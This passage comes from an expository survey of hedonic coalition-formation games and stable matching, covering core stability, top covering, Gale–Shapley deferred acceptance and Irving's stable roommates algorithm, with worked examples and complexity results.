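The same reasoning works for any cycle. A player on the cycle can gain only in a smaller coalition that still contains his favourite. That favourite is also on the cycle and will join only if his own favourite does, and so on round the cycle, so the coalition must contain the whole cycle and cannot be smaller. No member can therefore join a blocking coalition, which is enough to prove stability. With ties, a player on a long cycle may prefer to pair with another favourite outside it, so the argument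 fails.

Finding a top coalition is also easy when players are points in space and form pairs, each preferring a closer partner. Woeginger credits Arkin and colleagues with observing that these preferences follow a common ranking of pairs, from shortest distance to longest. The algorithm repeatedly pairs the two closest remaining players, checking at most n(n − 1)/2 distances per round. If six players stand on a line at positions 0, 3, 5, 9, 10 and 16, the algorithm first pairs 9 with 10, then 3 with 5, and finally 0 with 16. The players at 0 and 16 would both prefer someone nearer, but everyone nearer already has a closer partner.

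### Enemy-oriented games and maximum cliques

Enemy-oriented games have an equally simple common ranking, but its highest coalition is hard to find. A player would rather be alone than with an enemy, so only mutual friends can be together in a core stable partition. The acceptable coalitions are the cliques in the graph of mutual friendships. Each member of a clique of size s has s − 1 friends and no enemies in it, so players prefer larger cliques to smaller ones.

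The algorithm can ignore all other coalitions, because each contains a player who would rather be alone, and the partition gives that player something at least as good as being alone. A top coalition is therefore a maximum clique, meaning a clique with as many members as possible. A maximum clique always exists, so these games always have a core stable partition, but finding one such clique is NP-hard.

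A different algorithm cannot avoid this difficulty, because every core stable partition of such a game contains a maximum clique. Let K be a maximum clique of size k, and suppose that a core stable partition contains no coalition of size k. All its coalitions are cliques, so each has at most k − 1 members. Every member of K would then be better off in K, so K would block the partition, a contradiction.

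An algorithm that finds a core stable partition therefore also finds a maximum clique, which is the largest coalition in its output. This is why the search problem is NP-hard, which *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games* showed when it introduced these preferences. Friend-oriented games avoid this difficulty because their algorithm uses a different structure.

The choice of cliques matters in the following graph with seven players. Players 1, 2 and 3 are mutual friends, as are players 3, 4 and 5, and players 5, 6 and 7. There are no other friendships, so the maximum cliques are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}.

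| Partition | Core stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {345, 12, 67} | yes | the algorithm can choose 345 first |
| {123, 567, 4} | yes | the algorithm can choose 123 or 567 first |
| {123, 45, 67} | no | 567 blocks, since each member would have two friends instead of one |
| {12, 34, 56, 7} | no | all three maximum cliques block |

The third partition contains a maximum clique but is not core stable, because it does not divide the other players stably. If we remove a maximum clique from a core stable partition, the remaining coalitions are a core stable partition of the remaining players. They must therefore contain a maximum clique of the remaining graph, and so on. Every core stable partition is thus a possible output of the algorithm, and the only core stable partitions in this game are the first two in the table.

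Neither partition is strictly core stable. In {345, 12, 67}, players 1 and 2 would gain by forming 123, and player 3 would have two friends either way. In {123, 567, 4}, player 4 would gain by forming 345, and players 3 and 5 would lose nothing. The top-coalition property therefore does not guarantee a strictly core stable partition. Finding one in enemy-oriented games is harder still, and Chen and colleagues describe it as beyond NP.

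Dimitrov (2005), in *On top coalitions, common rankings, and semistrict core stability*, found a condition between core stability and strict core stability that the algorithm's partition always satisfies. A partition is semistrictly core stable unless some new coalition could form that leaves no member worse off and benefits at least one member from each old coalition it draws on. The coalition 123 is not an objection to {345, 12, 67}, because player 3 is its only member from 345 and he gains nothing. In general, among the old coalitions that lose members to a new one, the algorithm chose one first. The members who leave that coalition weakly prefer it to the new one, so none of them gains.

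If the input listed every clique, a scan would find the largest in time proportional to the list's length, but the list can be exponentially longer than the friendship graph. Some problems also remain hard when only coalitions connected in a communication network may form. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the core stable partition is unique, even when the network is a star.

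### Players who only approve or reject coalitions

In some games, each player approves some coalitions and rejects the rest, and is indifferent among those they approve and among those they reject. A coalition can then block only if every member approves it and rejects their current one.

*Boolean Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2015) proved that a core stable partition always exists when each player either approves or rejects each coalition. The algorithm repeatedly removes a coalition that all its members approve, which is a top coalition because none of them can do better. When no such coalition remains, the algorithm puts each remaining player in a coalition alone. These players cannot block the partition, because any coalition they form includes someone who rejects it.

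The game need not have the top-coalition property. Suppose player 1 approves only {1,2}, player 2 only {2,3}, and player 3 only {1,3}. No coalition has the approval of all its members, so there is no top coalition. With finer preferences, a cycle like this can leave the core empty. Here every partition is core stable, because every coalition has a member who rejects it and so would not gain by joining it.

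Peters strengthened this result in *Complexity of Hedonic Games with Dichotomous Preferences*, showing that a partition can be both core stable and individually stable. In each round, the algorithm chooses a unanimously approved coalition that it cannot enlarge without losing someone's approval. At the end, it puts all the remaining players in one coalition. If it left them alone, one might want to join another who disapproves of both being alone and being in the pair, and so has no reason to refuse.

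The existence proof does not give an efficient algorithm, because a unanimously approved coalition may be hard to find. Peters proved this for players who use logical formulas to describe the coalitions they approve. His reduction starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a given formula true. Each variable becomes a player, and all the players approve the same coalitions. They approve a coalition if the formula is true when its members' variables are set to true and all the others to false.

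For example, take players x, y and z and the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)". If x is true, z must be true and y false. If x is false, y must be true and z false. The players therefore approve only the coalitions xz and y, and {xz, y} is core stable. In general, if the players approve any coalition at all, every core stable partition must contain an approved one, because otherwise the approved coalition would block it. An efficient algorithm for finding core stable partitions would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. (The case in which all variables are false corresponds to no coalition, but it is easy to check separately.)

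The problem is still easier than finding core stable partitions in additively separable games. A general-purpose satisfiability solver can find a unanimously approved coalition or show that none exists, so the algorithm needs at most n solver calls. Each call looks for a non-empty set of remaining players in which every member's formula is true. Aziz and colleagues proposed using such solvers, but their direct translation of core stability has a separate condition for every possible coalition, so it is exponentially long. Removing one coalition at a time avoids this exponential length. In enemy-oriented games, a solver can also find each maximum clique in a few calls by testing different sizes.

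In several kinds of approve-or-reject games, Peters found that polynomial time is enough without a solver:

- **Short lists or small coalitions:** The algorithm checks every listed coalition, or every coalition up to a fixed size. This includes games in which players approve only pairs or being alone.
- **Anonymous preferences:** The algorithm counts the remaining players who approve each size, much as it would to verify a partition.
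- **Intervals:** If the players stand in a line and approve only coalitions of consecutive players, there are only n(n + 1)/2 coalitions to check.
- **Majority games:** Friendship is mutual, and a player approves a coalition if his friends make up at least half of it, counting himself as a member but not as a friend.

In majority games, the number of approved coalitions can be exponential, but the algorithm only needs to form pairs of friends, since both members approve such a pair. Once no two remaining players are friends, they cannot form a coalition that any of them approves, so the partition is core stable.

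Peters obtained Nash stability as well by grouping players into pairs and triangles of friends, chosen to include as many players as possible. An algorithm by Hell and Kirkpatrick finds such a grouping in polynomial time. If a player left over would approve joining a pair, he must be friends with both members, so the three could form a triangle. If he would approve joining a triangle, he must have at least two friends in it, so the four players could split into two pairs of friends. Either change would include one more player, which is impossible because the grouping already includes as many as possible.

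For individual stability alone, Peters gave an algorithm that works for every approve-or-reject game. It first puts each player who approves of being alone in a separate coalition. Other players then join these coalitions one by one if they approve of the resulting coalition and its existing members accept them. When no more can join, the algorithm puts the remaining players together in one coalition. It checks whether a player approves of a coalition at most about n³ times.

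The strict core is much harder. Suppose player 1 approves only 12, player 2 approves 12 and 23, and player 3 approves only 23. Players 1 and 3 cannot both be satisfied, and whichever is left out can form a weakly blocking pair with player 2, who is equally happy with either, so no partition is strictly core stable. Peters proved that deciding whether a strictly core stable partition exists is NP-complete even if each player approves at most one coalition. The complexity for intervals was left open, but the method with pairs and triangles solves the problem in polynomial time for majority games.

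## Strongly connected components and the top covering algorithm

In enemy-oriented games, every core stable partition contains a maximum clique, which is hard to find. Friend-oriented games use the same kind of friendship graph, but a player accepts any number of extra enemies in exchange for one more friend. In these games, an algorithm can find a core stable partition just by working out which players can reach one another along the arrows of the graph.

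A strongly connected component is a set of players who can all reach one another by following arrows, and to which no further player can be added. Every player belongs to exactly one component, so the components form a partition. Arrows may lead from one component to another, but no path leads back, because the players in both would then belong to a single component.

Dimitrov, Borm, Hendrickx and Sung proved in *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games* that this partition is strictly core stable. The following argument is close to the one in Woeginger's survey. Suppose a coalition S weakly blocks the partition. Among the components that share players with S, choose one, C, with no arrows to any of the others. Such a component exists because a path that leaves a component never returns to it. The players in both C and S then have no friends in S outside C.

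- If S leaves out part of C, an arrow leads from some player in both C and S to a player in C who is not in S. The first player would lose a friend by joining S and gain none, so he would be worse off.
- If S contains all of C and other players too, those others are enemies of everyone in C. The members of C would have the same friends as before and more enemies.
- If S equals C, nobody's coalition changes.

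S therefore cannot weakly block the partition.

A search forwards along the arrows from a player finds everyone he can reach, and a search backwards finds everyone who can reach him. The players found by both searches form his component. Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all the components in a single search, in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of players plus the number of arrows.

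In the four-player game from the first section, 1 and 2 are mutual friends, as are 3 and 4, while 1 also likes 3 and 4 also likes 2. The arrows form a cycle from 1 to 3 to 4 to 2 and back to 1, so all four players are in one component and the algorithm outputs {1234}. The first section showed that the partition {12, 34} is core stable, and it is also strictly core stable. Players 2 and 3 would be worse off in any other coalition, and players 1 and 4 would each lose a friend if they left without them. Players 1 and 4 prefer {1234}, where each has two friends, while players 2 and 3 prefer the pairs.

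Klaus, Klijn and Özbilen (2023) proved in *Core Stability and Strategy-Proofness in Hedonic Coalition Formation Problems with Friend-Oriented Preferences* that every other core stable partition divides components into smaller coalitions. A coalition that is not strongly connected contains a group with no friends among the other members, and this group would gain by leaving. Some components cannot be divided. If five players stand in a circle and each likes only the next one, the only core stable partition puts all five together, although each has one friend and three enemies.

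Klaus and colleagues also showed that the proof works whenever an additional enemy makes a player worse off and an additional friend makes him better off, however many enemies come with that friend. The proof therefore does not depend on counting friends, and a player may like some friends more than others.

Choosing the component partition also gives players no reason to lie about their friends, and no other rule that always produces a core stable partition does this. For example, suppose player 1 likes 2, player 2 likes 1 and 3, and player 3 likes 1. Both {123} and {12, 3} are core stable. If a rule chose {12, 3}, player 2 could pretend to like only player 3. The reported friendships would then form a circle, so the rule would have to choose {123}, and player 2 would be with both his friends.

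### Top responsive preferences

Alcalde and Revilla (2003), in *Researching with Whom?*, introduced a more general condition for researchers who form teams. It uses a player's choice set in a group X, which is the coalition he would form if he could pick any members of X to join him. His preferences are top responsive if they meet three requirements:

- He has exactly one choice set in every group that contains him.
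- He prefers X to Y if he prefers his choice set in X to his choice set in Y.
- If his choice set is the same in both and X is a proper subset of Y, he prefers X.

In a friend-oriented game, a player's choice set in X consists of himself and all his friends in X. If players judge a coalition by its best member, rank players without ties, and prefer smaller coalitions when the best member is the same, the choice set consists of the player and his favourite in X.

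The top covering algorithm finds a stable partition for all such preferences. In the simplified version by Dimitrov and Sung, it starts with all players and repeats these steps until nobody is left:

1. For each remaining player, find his choice set among the remaining players and draw arrows from him to its other members.
2. For each remaining player, find the set consisting of himself and everyone he can reach along the arrows.
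3. Make the smallest of these sets a coalition and remove its members. If several are equally small, choose any of them.

All members of the chosen set can reach one another, because otherwise one of them would have a smaller set.

The algorithm only has to ask players which of two coalitions they prefer, so it doesn't need their complete rankings. Player j is in i's choice set in X exactly when i prefers X to X without j. If j is in the choice set, removing j leaves i with a worse choice set, so i prefers X. Otherwise, removing j leaves the same choice set in a smaller coalition, so i prefers X without j. With n players, the algorithm makes fewer than n³/3 comparisons.

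For example, suppose each player has a list of ideal teams. He judges a coalition by the best team it contains from his list, and breaks ties in favour of the smaller coalition. These preferences are top responsive, and his choice set is the best team on his list whose members are all still available.

| Player | Ideal teams, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 14, alone |
| 2 | 23, alone |
| 3 | 123, 35, alone |
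| 4 | 145, 45, alone |
| 5 | 25, 45, alone |

No coalition is the favourite of all its members, so the method of removing top coalitions cannot start. The top covering algorithm draws arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 1 and 2, from 4 to 1 and 5, and from 5 to 2. Players 1, 2 and 3 can reach only one another. Player 5 can reach these three, and player 4 can reach everyone. The smallest set of reachable players is 123, which becomes the first coalition. Players 4 and 5 can no longer have their first choices, so both now have the choice set 45, and the output is {123, 45}.

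Player 1 would rather be in coalition 12, but player 2 would not join without player 3. Player 2 would rather be in 23, but player 3 would not join without player 1. If the algorithm had instead started with player 5's larger set, 1235, players 1, 2 and 3 would have left to form 123 without player 5.

Alcalde and Revilla proved that top responsiveness guarantees a core stable partition, and Dimitrov and Sung (2005), in *Top responsiveness and stable partitions in coalition formation games*, showed that it alone also guarantees a strictly core stable one. Suppose S weakly blocks the algorithm's partition, and let C be the first coalition the algorithm formed that shares a player i with S. All members of S were still available when C formed. C contains i's choice set among the available players, so i would be worse off in S unless S contained that choice set too. The same applies to each player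 in that choice set, then to each player in their choice sets, and so on, so S must contain all of C. If S has other members too, i prefers C because it is smaller, and if S equals C, nobody gains.

In friend-oriented games, the algorithm removes the strongly connected components one at a time, starting with one that has no arrows to the others. With best-member preferences, it forms the same cycles as the top-trading-cycle method. However, it does not check whether preferences are top responsive. In *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, Aziz and Brandl left open how hard this is to check when the input lists acceptable coalitions.

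### Mutual choices and Nash stability

The top covering algorithm's partition need not be Nash stable, since a player may want to join someone who does not want them. Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete even for friend-oriented games. Chen and colleagues found that the problem is easy if removing at most two arrows leaves the friendship graph without cycles, but NP-hard if three must be removed.

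The difficulty does not arise if choices are mutual, meaning that whenever i is in j's choice set in some group, j is also in i's choice set in that group. The algorithm then never separates a player from anyone in his original choice set, and Dimitrov and Sung showed that a Nash stable partition exists.

Aziz and Brandl proved that the algorithm's partition is stable against an even wider range of moves. With mutual choices, no group of players can move to new or existing coalitions, or trade places, so that one of them gains and none of them loses. Strict core stability and Nash stability do not guarantee this by themselves, as a game with four players shows:

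- Player 1 ranks 12 first, then 14.
- Player 2 ranks 23 first, then 12.
- Player 3 ranks 34 first, then 23.
- Player 4 ranks 14 first, then 34.

Each player ranks being alone next and everything else below that. The partition {12, 34} is strictly core stable and Nash stable, but players 2 and 4 would both gain by trading places, which gives {14, 23}.

### Bottom responsive preferences

Other players care most about whom they avoid. An avoid set of player i in X is a coalition that i ranks lowest among all those he could form within X. Preferences are bottom responsive if they meet two requirements:

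- A player prefers X to Y if he prefers every avoid set in X to every avoid set in Y.
- If X and Y have an avoid set in common and X is at least as large, he weakly prefers X.

Enemy-oriented preferences are an example. A player's avoid set consists of himself and his enemies in X, and if two coalitions contain the same enemies, the larger one contains more friends.

Aziz and Brandl proved that every bottom responsive game has a partition that is both core stable and individually stable, and their proof gives a process for reaching one. The process starts with everyone alone and lets a group of players move whenever all of them gain and nobody in the coalitions they join loses. For each player, the set containing only that player is always an avoid set in their current coalition, so players who move can gain only by entering larger coalitions. If we list the coalition sizes from largest to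 smallest, each move increases the first number that changes. The process therefore never returns to an earlier partition and must end.

If only one player moves at a time, the process ends quickly. A player who leaves a coalition of size a must join one that already has at least a members, which raises the sum of the squared coalition sizes by at least 2. This sum starts at n and cannot exceed n², so there are at most n(n − 1)/2 moves. An individually stable partition is therefore easy to find. For core stability, the process must also allow groups to move together, and in enemy-oriented games, finding a group that wants to move can mean finding a large clique.

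When mutuality holds and every group has a single avoid set, Aziz and Brandl also obtained a partition in which no group can move or trade places so that all its members gain. This partition need not be strictly core stable, because the seven-player enemy-oriented game in the previous section has only mutual friendships but no strictly core stable partition.

### Checking a partition can be harder than finding one

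Chen and colleagues prove that checking whether a given partition is stable is coNP-complete in friend-oriented games. They again reduce from exact cover by 3-sets, here with 3m elements, to deciding whether a particular partition has a blocking coalition.

The players for the elements form a ring of groups, and each group can leave only if the next one does. A blocking coalition must therefore contain at least seven players for every element. Each group also needs a friend from a triple that contains its element, and the six players who represent a triple join only if all six do. So the triples in a blocking coalition cover every element, but they might overlap.

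To rule this out, the reduction limits the coalition's size. Each element has one player who starts with one friend and 27m − 1 enemies. A blocking coalition would again give him only one friend, so he gains only if it contains fewer of his enemies, and therefore at most 27m members. A coalition with k triples has at least 21m + 6k members, so k is at most m. Since m triples can cover 3m elements only if none overlap, a blocking coalition exists exactly when there is an exact cover.

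The problem remains coNP-complete for the core and the strict core even if the graph can be drawn without crossing arrows and no player has arrows to or from more than four others. It is also coNP-complete if removing a single arrow would leave the graph without cycles. If the graph has no cycles, the problem is easy, because every component is a single player and the only core stable partition leaves everyone alone.

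Some blocking coalitions are easy to find. To look for one in which every member has more friends than before, an algorithm can repeatedly delete any player who does not have more friends among the remaining players than in his current coalition. If any players are left, they block the partition. If nobody is left, every blocking coalition contains a player who has the same number of friends as before and fewer enemies, so it is smaller than that player's current coalition.

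In the partition {12, 34} of the four-player game, this procedure first deletes players 2 and 3, who are with their only friends. Players 1 and 4 then have no friends left, so it deletes them too. Any blocking coalition would have to be a single player, but no player prefers to be alone, so the partition is core stable. In general, if no coalition in the partition has more than k members, the algorithm only needs to check coalitions with fewer than k members, which takes polynomial time for fixed k. The hard cases involve large coalitions whose members may accept the same number of friends to have fewer enemies.

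### Neutral players

A player may also be indifferent to some of the others. These neutral players do not affect how the player values a coalition, so the additive values for friends, neutral players and enemies are n, 0 and −1 in friend-oriented games, and 1, 0 and −n in enemy-oriented ones. Ota, Barrot and colleagues found in *Core Stability in Hedonic Games among Friends and Enemies* that a game with neutral players may have no stable partition.

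| Game with neutral players | Core | Strict core |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-oriented | never empty, partition found in polynomial time | can be empty, Sigma-2-p-complete to decide |
| Enemy-oriented | can be empty, Sigma-2-p-complete to decide | can be empty, Sigma-2-p-complete to decide |

In friend-oriented games, the strongly connected components still form a core stable partition. The earlier proof needs only one change. If S contains all of C and other players too, the others may now be neutral to the members of C instead of enemies. The members of C may then be no worse off in S, but they do not gain either, so S cannot block the partition.

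S can still weakly block it. Suppose players 1 and 3 both like player 2 and dislike each other, while player 2 is neutral to both. If 2 is with 1, then 3 can gain by forming a pair with 2, who loses nothing. If 2 is with 3, player 1 can do the same. If all three are together, 1 and 2 can form a pair without 3, and if 2 is alone, either of the others can join him. The strict core is therefore empty. These preferences are not top responsive, because player 2 has several equally good choice sets in the full group.

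A friend-oriented game with neutral players may also have no individually stable partition, and Chen and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. They also found that checking core stability remains coNP-complete even if no coalition in the given partition has more than three members. The limit on the size of blocking coalitions no longer holds, because a player can reduce his number of enemies by joining a much larger coalition full of neutral players.

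Enemy-oriented games lose their common ranking when neutral players are added, because members of the same coalition may then have different numbers of friends. Ota and colleagues constructed a game with an empty core from 15 players, in five groups of three around a circle:

- Players in the same group are friends.
- Each player likes all three players in the next group.
- Each player likes two players in the previous group and is neutral to the third.
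- Players in groups that are not next to each other are enemies.

Only neighbouring groups can share a coalition. When two do, players in the first group have five friends each and players in the second have four. Ota and colleagues show that a core stable partition could not split any group or leave two neighbouring groups both unpaired. With five groups, the only possibility is two pairs and one group left over. Players in the leftover group have two friends each, and those in the group before it have four. If these two groups join, the numbers rise to four and five, so the two groups block the partition. The groups behave like the five players at the round table, although no player assigns any value other than 1, 0 or −15.

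## Coalitions of two and three players

A fixed limit on the size of coalitions makes partitions easy to check, so the existence problem is in NP. With pairs, an efficient algorithm finds a core stable partition or shows that none exists, as long as nobody is indifferent between two partners. With triples, the existence problem is usually NP-complete.

A matching is a partition into coalitions of at most two players, and it is called stable if it is core stable. Each player only has to rank his possible partners.

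### Pairs between two sides

In the marriage problem, n men rank n women, the women rank the men, and only a man and a woman can form a pair. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists. Their algorithm, deferred acceptance, repeats two steps until every man has a partner:

1. Each man without a partner proposes to his favourite among the women who have not yet rejected him.
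2. Each woman keeps the man she likes best among her new proposers and the man she already has, and rejects the others.

A woman's acceptance is only provisional, because she can drop a man as soon as a better one proposes. Plus' *Finding stable sets of pairings*, an article in an online mathematics magazine, has an example with these rankings:

| Man | His ranking | Woman | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
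| Andy | Anne, Elena, Heather, Laura | Anne | Jamie, Ross, Andy, Colin |
| Colin | Anne, Elena, Heather, Laura | Elena | Ross, Andy, Colin, Jamie |
| Jamie | Elena, Heather, Anne, Laura | Heather | Andy, Colin, Jamie, Ross |
| Ross | Heather, Anne, Elena, Laura | Laura | Ross, Jamie, Andy, Colin |

In the first round, Andy and Colin both propose to Anne, who keeps Andy. Elena keeps Jamie and Heather keeps Ross. Colin then proposes to Elena, who drops Jamie. Jamie proposes to Heather, who drops Ross, and Ross proposes to Anne, who drops Andy. The chain continues until Heather drops Colin for Andy, and Colin proposes to Laura, whom every man ranks last. The final pairs are Andy and Heather, Colin and Laura, Jamie and Anne, and Ross and Elena.

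No pair blocks the result. If a man prefers some woman to his partner, he must have proposed to her earlier, and she rejected him for someone she liked better. A woman only changes partners for a man she prefers, so she also prefers her final partner to the man she rejected and would not leave her partner for him.

No man proposes to the same woman twice, so there are at most n² proposals. The example takes 13 of a possible 16. Lecture notes from Carleton University show that the order of the proposals does not affect the result. Every man gets the best partner he has in any stable matching, and every woman gets the worst partner she has in any stable matching. If the women in the example proposed instead, they would reach the same matching in seven proposals, so it is the only stable one.

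The algorithm also works if some people would rather be alone than with certain partners. Some people may then stay single, but Gale and Sotomayor proved that the same people are single in every stable matching.

### Why satisfying blocking pairs can fail

As the first section mentioned, the simpler process of letting blocking pairs form can go on forever even when a stable matching exists. Tamura found an example with four men and four women, in which the two former partners of each blocking pair form a pair as well. Chen (2019), in *Reaching Stable Marriage via Divorces is Hard*, gives the preferences, here with the letters from Woeginger's survey:

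| Man | His ranking | Woman | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, Z, W, Y | W | A, C, B, D |
| B | Y, W, X, Z | X | B, D, C, A |
| C | Z, X, Y, W | Y | C, A, D, B |
| D | W, Y, Z, X | Z | D, B, A, C |

If the process starts from AW, BX, CZ, DY, there is only one blocking pair at every stage:

| Matching | Blocking pair |
|---|---|
| AW, BX, CZ, DY | AZ |
| AZ, BX, CW, DY | CY |
| AZ, BX, CY, DW | BW |
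| AZ, BW, CY, DX | DZ |
| AX, BW, CY, DZ | CX |
| AY, BW, CX, DZ | AW |
| AW, BY, CX, DZ | DY |
| AW, BZ, CX, DY | BX |

When B and X form a pair, C and Z are left together, which restores the first matching. Of the 24 possible matchings in this game, Woeginger counts five that are stable, three that lead to a stable one, and 16 from which the process never ends. Deferred acceptance needs only one round, because each of the four men has a different favourite.

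Donald Knuth had already found a cycle with three men and three women. *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025) points out that choosing a different blocking pair in Knuth's example leads to a stable matching. Tan and Su proved that some sequence of blocking pairs always leads to a stable matching when each side has at most three people and all rankings are complete and strict.

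Tamura's example depends on the rule that the former partners of a blocking pair must pair up with each other. If they may stay single, every matching can reach a stable one through some sequence of blocking pairs. Chen proved that, under the rule, deciding whether a given matching can lead to a stable one is NP-hard when people may refuse some partners.

### Pairs within one group

In the roommates problem, any two players can form a pair, and a stable matching may not exist. Irving (1985), in *An Efficient Algorithm for the "Stable Roommates" Problem*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether one exists. Knuth had suggested that this problem might be NP-complete. Irving's algorithm assumes an even number of players, each of whom ranks all the others without ties.

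In the first phase, each player starts by proposing to the first person on his list. A player who receives several proposals holds the best and rejects the others, and anyone who is rejected proposes to the next person on his list. Unlike in the marriage problem, a player can hold one person's proposal while someone else holds his.

If every other player rejects the same player, there is no stable matching. Otherwise, each player ends up holding one proposal. He then deletes from his list everyone he ranks below that proposer, and they delete him from theirs.

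Irving gives this example with six players:

| Player | Full list | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 2, 5, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 5, 1, 4 | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 1, 6, 2 | 5, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 6, 5, 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 3, 6, 1 | 4, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

Player 4 holds a proposal from 1, rejects 3, and later drops 1 for 5. Player 1 then proposes to 6, who drops 2. At the end of the phase, 1 and 6 hold each other's proposals, 2 holds 4's, 3 holds 2's, 4 holds 5's, and 5 holds 3's. Player 4 therefore deletes 1 and 3, whom he ranks below 5.

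A rejection never separates two players who could be partners in a stable matching. Suppose one did, and consider the first such rejection, in which y rejects x for z. In a stable matching that pairs x with y, player z must have a partner he prefers to y, because otherwise y and z would block it. But z proposes in order of preference, so this better partner had already rejected him. That earlier rejection also separated two players who are partners in a stable matching, which contradicts the assumption that y's rejection of x was the first.

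The second phase shortens the remaining lists by finding a rotation, a cycle of players who can all move from their first choices to their second. To find one, the algorithm starts with any player who has at least two names left. It goes to the second name on that player's list, then to the last name on that second person's list, and repeats these two steps until a player recurs. In the example, the second name on 3's list is 2, and the last name on 2's list is 4. The second name on 4's list is 5, and the last name on 5's list is 3, so the rotation consists of players 3 and 4.

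For each player in the rotation, the algorithm makes his first choice reject him, and he then proposes to his second choice. Player 3 moves from 5 to 2, and player 4 moves from 2 to 5. Player 2 now holds a proposal from 3 and deletes 4 and 5, and player 5 holds one from 4 and deletes 2 and 3. Every list now has one name, which gives the stable matching {16, 23, 45}. In larger games, the algorithm may have to eliminate several rotations. If a list becomes empty, there is no stable matching.

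Eliminating a rotation may rule out some stable matchings, but never all of them. After the first phase, each player is last on the list of his first choice. Suppose 3 is matched with his first choice, 5. Player 5 prefers 4 to 3, so 4 must be matched with someone he likes better than 5, which can only be his first choice, 2. The same argument applies to each player in a rotation in turn, so either all of them get their first choices or none do. Irving proved that if they all do in some stable matching, moving them all to their second choices gives another stable matching. In this example, the matching that gives 3 and 4 their first choices, {16, 24, 35}, is not stable, because 2 and 5 would block it.

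The algorithm needs only its first phase for Gale and Shapley's four-player example with no stable matching:

- Player 1 ranks 2, then 3, then 4.
- Player 2 ranks 3, then 1, then 4.
- Player 3 ranks 1, then 2, then 4.
- Player 4 ranks 1, then 2, then 3.

Player 1 proposes to 2, player 2 to 3, and player 3 to 1, and all three hold these proposals. Player 4 then proposes to each of them in turn, and each rejects him. He has no possible partner, so no stable matching exists.

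The first phase does not always reveal that no stable matching exists. In another of Irving's examples, it leaves players 1, 2 and 3 with only one another on their lists, and likewise players 4, 5 and 6. Everyone holds a proposal, but three players cannot divide into pairs. Eliminating the rotation of 1, 2 and 3 leaves their lists empty.

With n players, the algorithm takes on the order of n² steps, proportional to the total length of the preference lists. Rosenbaum (2025), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Stable Roommates Solvability*, proved that even deciding whether a stable matching exists requires on the order of n² yes-or-no questions about individual players' preferences. The proof uses games in which a cycle like the one in the four-player example could be in any of about n² places. Irving's algorithm is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Tan showed that when no stable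 matching exists, an algorithm can also produce a short proof of this in about n² steps.

### What ties change

In the marriage problem, ties are harmless if everyone accepts every partner. We can break them arbitrarily and run deferred acceptance. Any pair that blocks the resulting matching under the original preferences would also block it under the strict preferences that tie-breaking produces, so the matching is stable.

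The same method can fail for roommates. Suppose player 1 in the four-player example is indifferent between 2 and 3. If we rank 2 first, we get the original game, which has no stable matching. If we rank 3 first, players 1 and 3 are each other's favourites, and {13, 24} is stable. In general, a game with ties has a stable matching exactly when some way of breaking the ties gives a game that has one. The number of ways to break the ties can be exponential, and Ronn proved that deciding whether a game with ties has a stable matching is NP-complete.

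Ties also cause difficulties in the marriage problem when people can refuse partners. Suppose man 1 likes women 1 and 2 equally, man 2 accepts only woman 1, woman 1 prefers man 1 to man 2, and woman 2 accepts only man 1. If man 1 is with woman 1, the other two are single, but the matching is stable because he gains nothing by switching to woman 2. If man 1 is with woman 2 and man 2 is with woman 1, everyone has a partner, and the matching is also stable. Finding a stable matching is still easy, but deciding whether some stable matching gives everyone a partner is NP-complete, even if nobody accepts more than three partners.

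### Players who judge a coalition by its worst member

Cechlárová and Hajduková found that a variant of Irving's algorithm also works for some games that allow coalitions of any size. In these games, a player judges a coalition by the member he likes least. If a coalition with more than two members blocks a partition, any two of them also block it, since removing the others cannot make either player's worst member worse. Checking coalitions of one or two players is therefore enough.

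Without ties, coalitions of four or more players are never stable. Four players form six pairs. Each player has only one least-liked companion in the coalition, so at most four of these pairs include a player with his least-liked companion. In any other pair, both players would gain by leaving the rest of the coalition. Larger coalitions have more pairs per player, so the same argument applies.

Coalitions of three can be stable. In the four-player roommates example, suppose players 1, 2 and 3 prefer any company to being alone. Among the three, player 1 likes 3 least, player 2 likes 1 least, and player 3 likes 2 least. Any pair of them would leave one player with his least-liked companion, so no two can both gain by leaving together. The partition {123, 4} is core stable, although the same preferences allow no stable matching into pairs.

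If preferences have no ties, Cechlárová and Hajduková's version of Irving's algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a core stable partition exists. They proved that the problem is NP-complete when ties are allowed.

### Triples from three sides

Knuth also asked whether the theory of stable marriage extends to three kinds of player, which the literature usually describes as men, women and dogs. Each family consists of one of each, and each player ranks the possible pairs of companions. Ng and Hirschberg, in *Three-dimensional Stable Matching Problems*, give an example with six players and no stable partition:

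| Player | Ranking of pairs, best first |
|---|---|
| M1 | W1D2, W1D1, W2D2, W2D1 |
| M2 | W2D2, W1D1, W2D1, W1D2 |
| W1 | M2D1, M1D2, M1D1, M2D2 |
| W2 | M2D1, M1D1, M2D2, M1D2 |
| D1 | M1W2, M1W1, M2W1, M2W2 |
| D2 | M1W1, M2W2, M1W2, M2W1 |

There are only four ways to form two families, and each has a blocking family:

| Partition | Blocking family |
|---|---|
| M1W1D1, M2W2D2 | M1W1D2 |
| M1W1D2, M2W2D1 | M2W1D1 |
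| M1W2D1, M2W1D2 | M1W1D2 |
| M1W2D2, M2W1D1 | M2W2D2 |

In the first row, for example, M1 and D2 would get their favourite pairs, and W1 would exchange D1 for D2.

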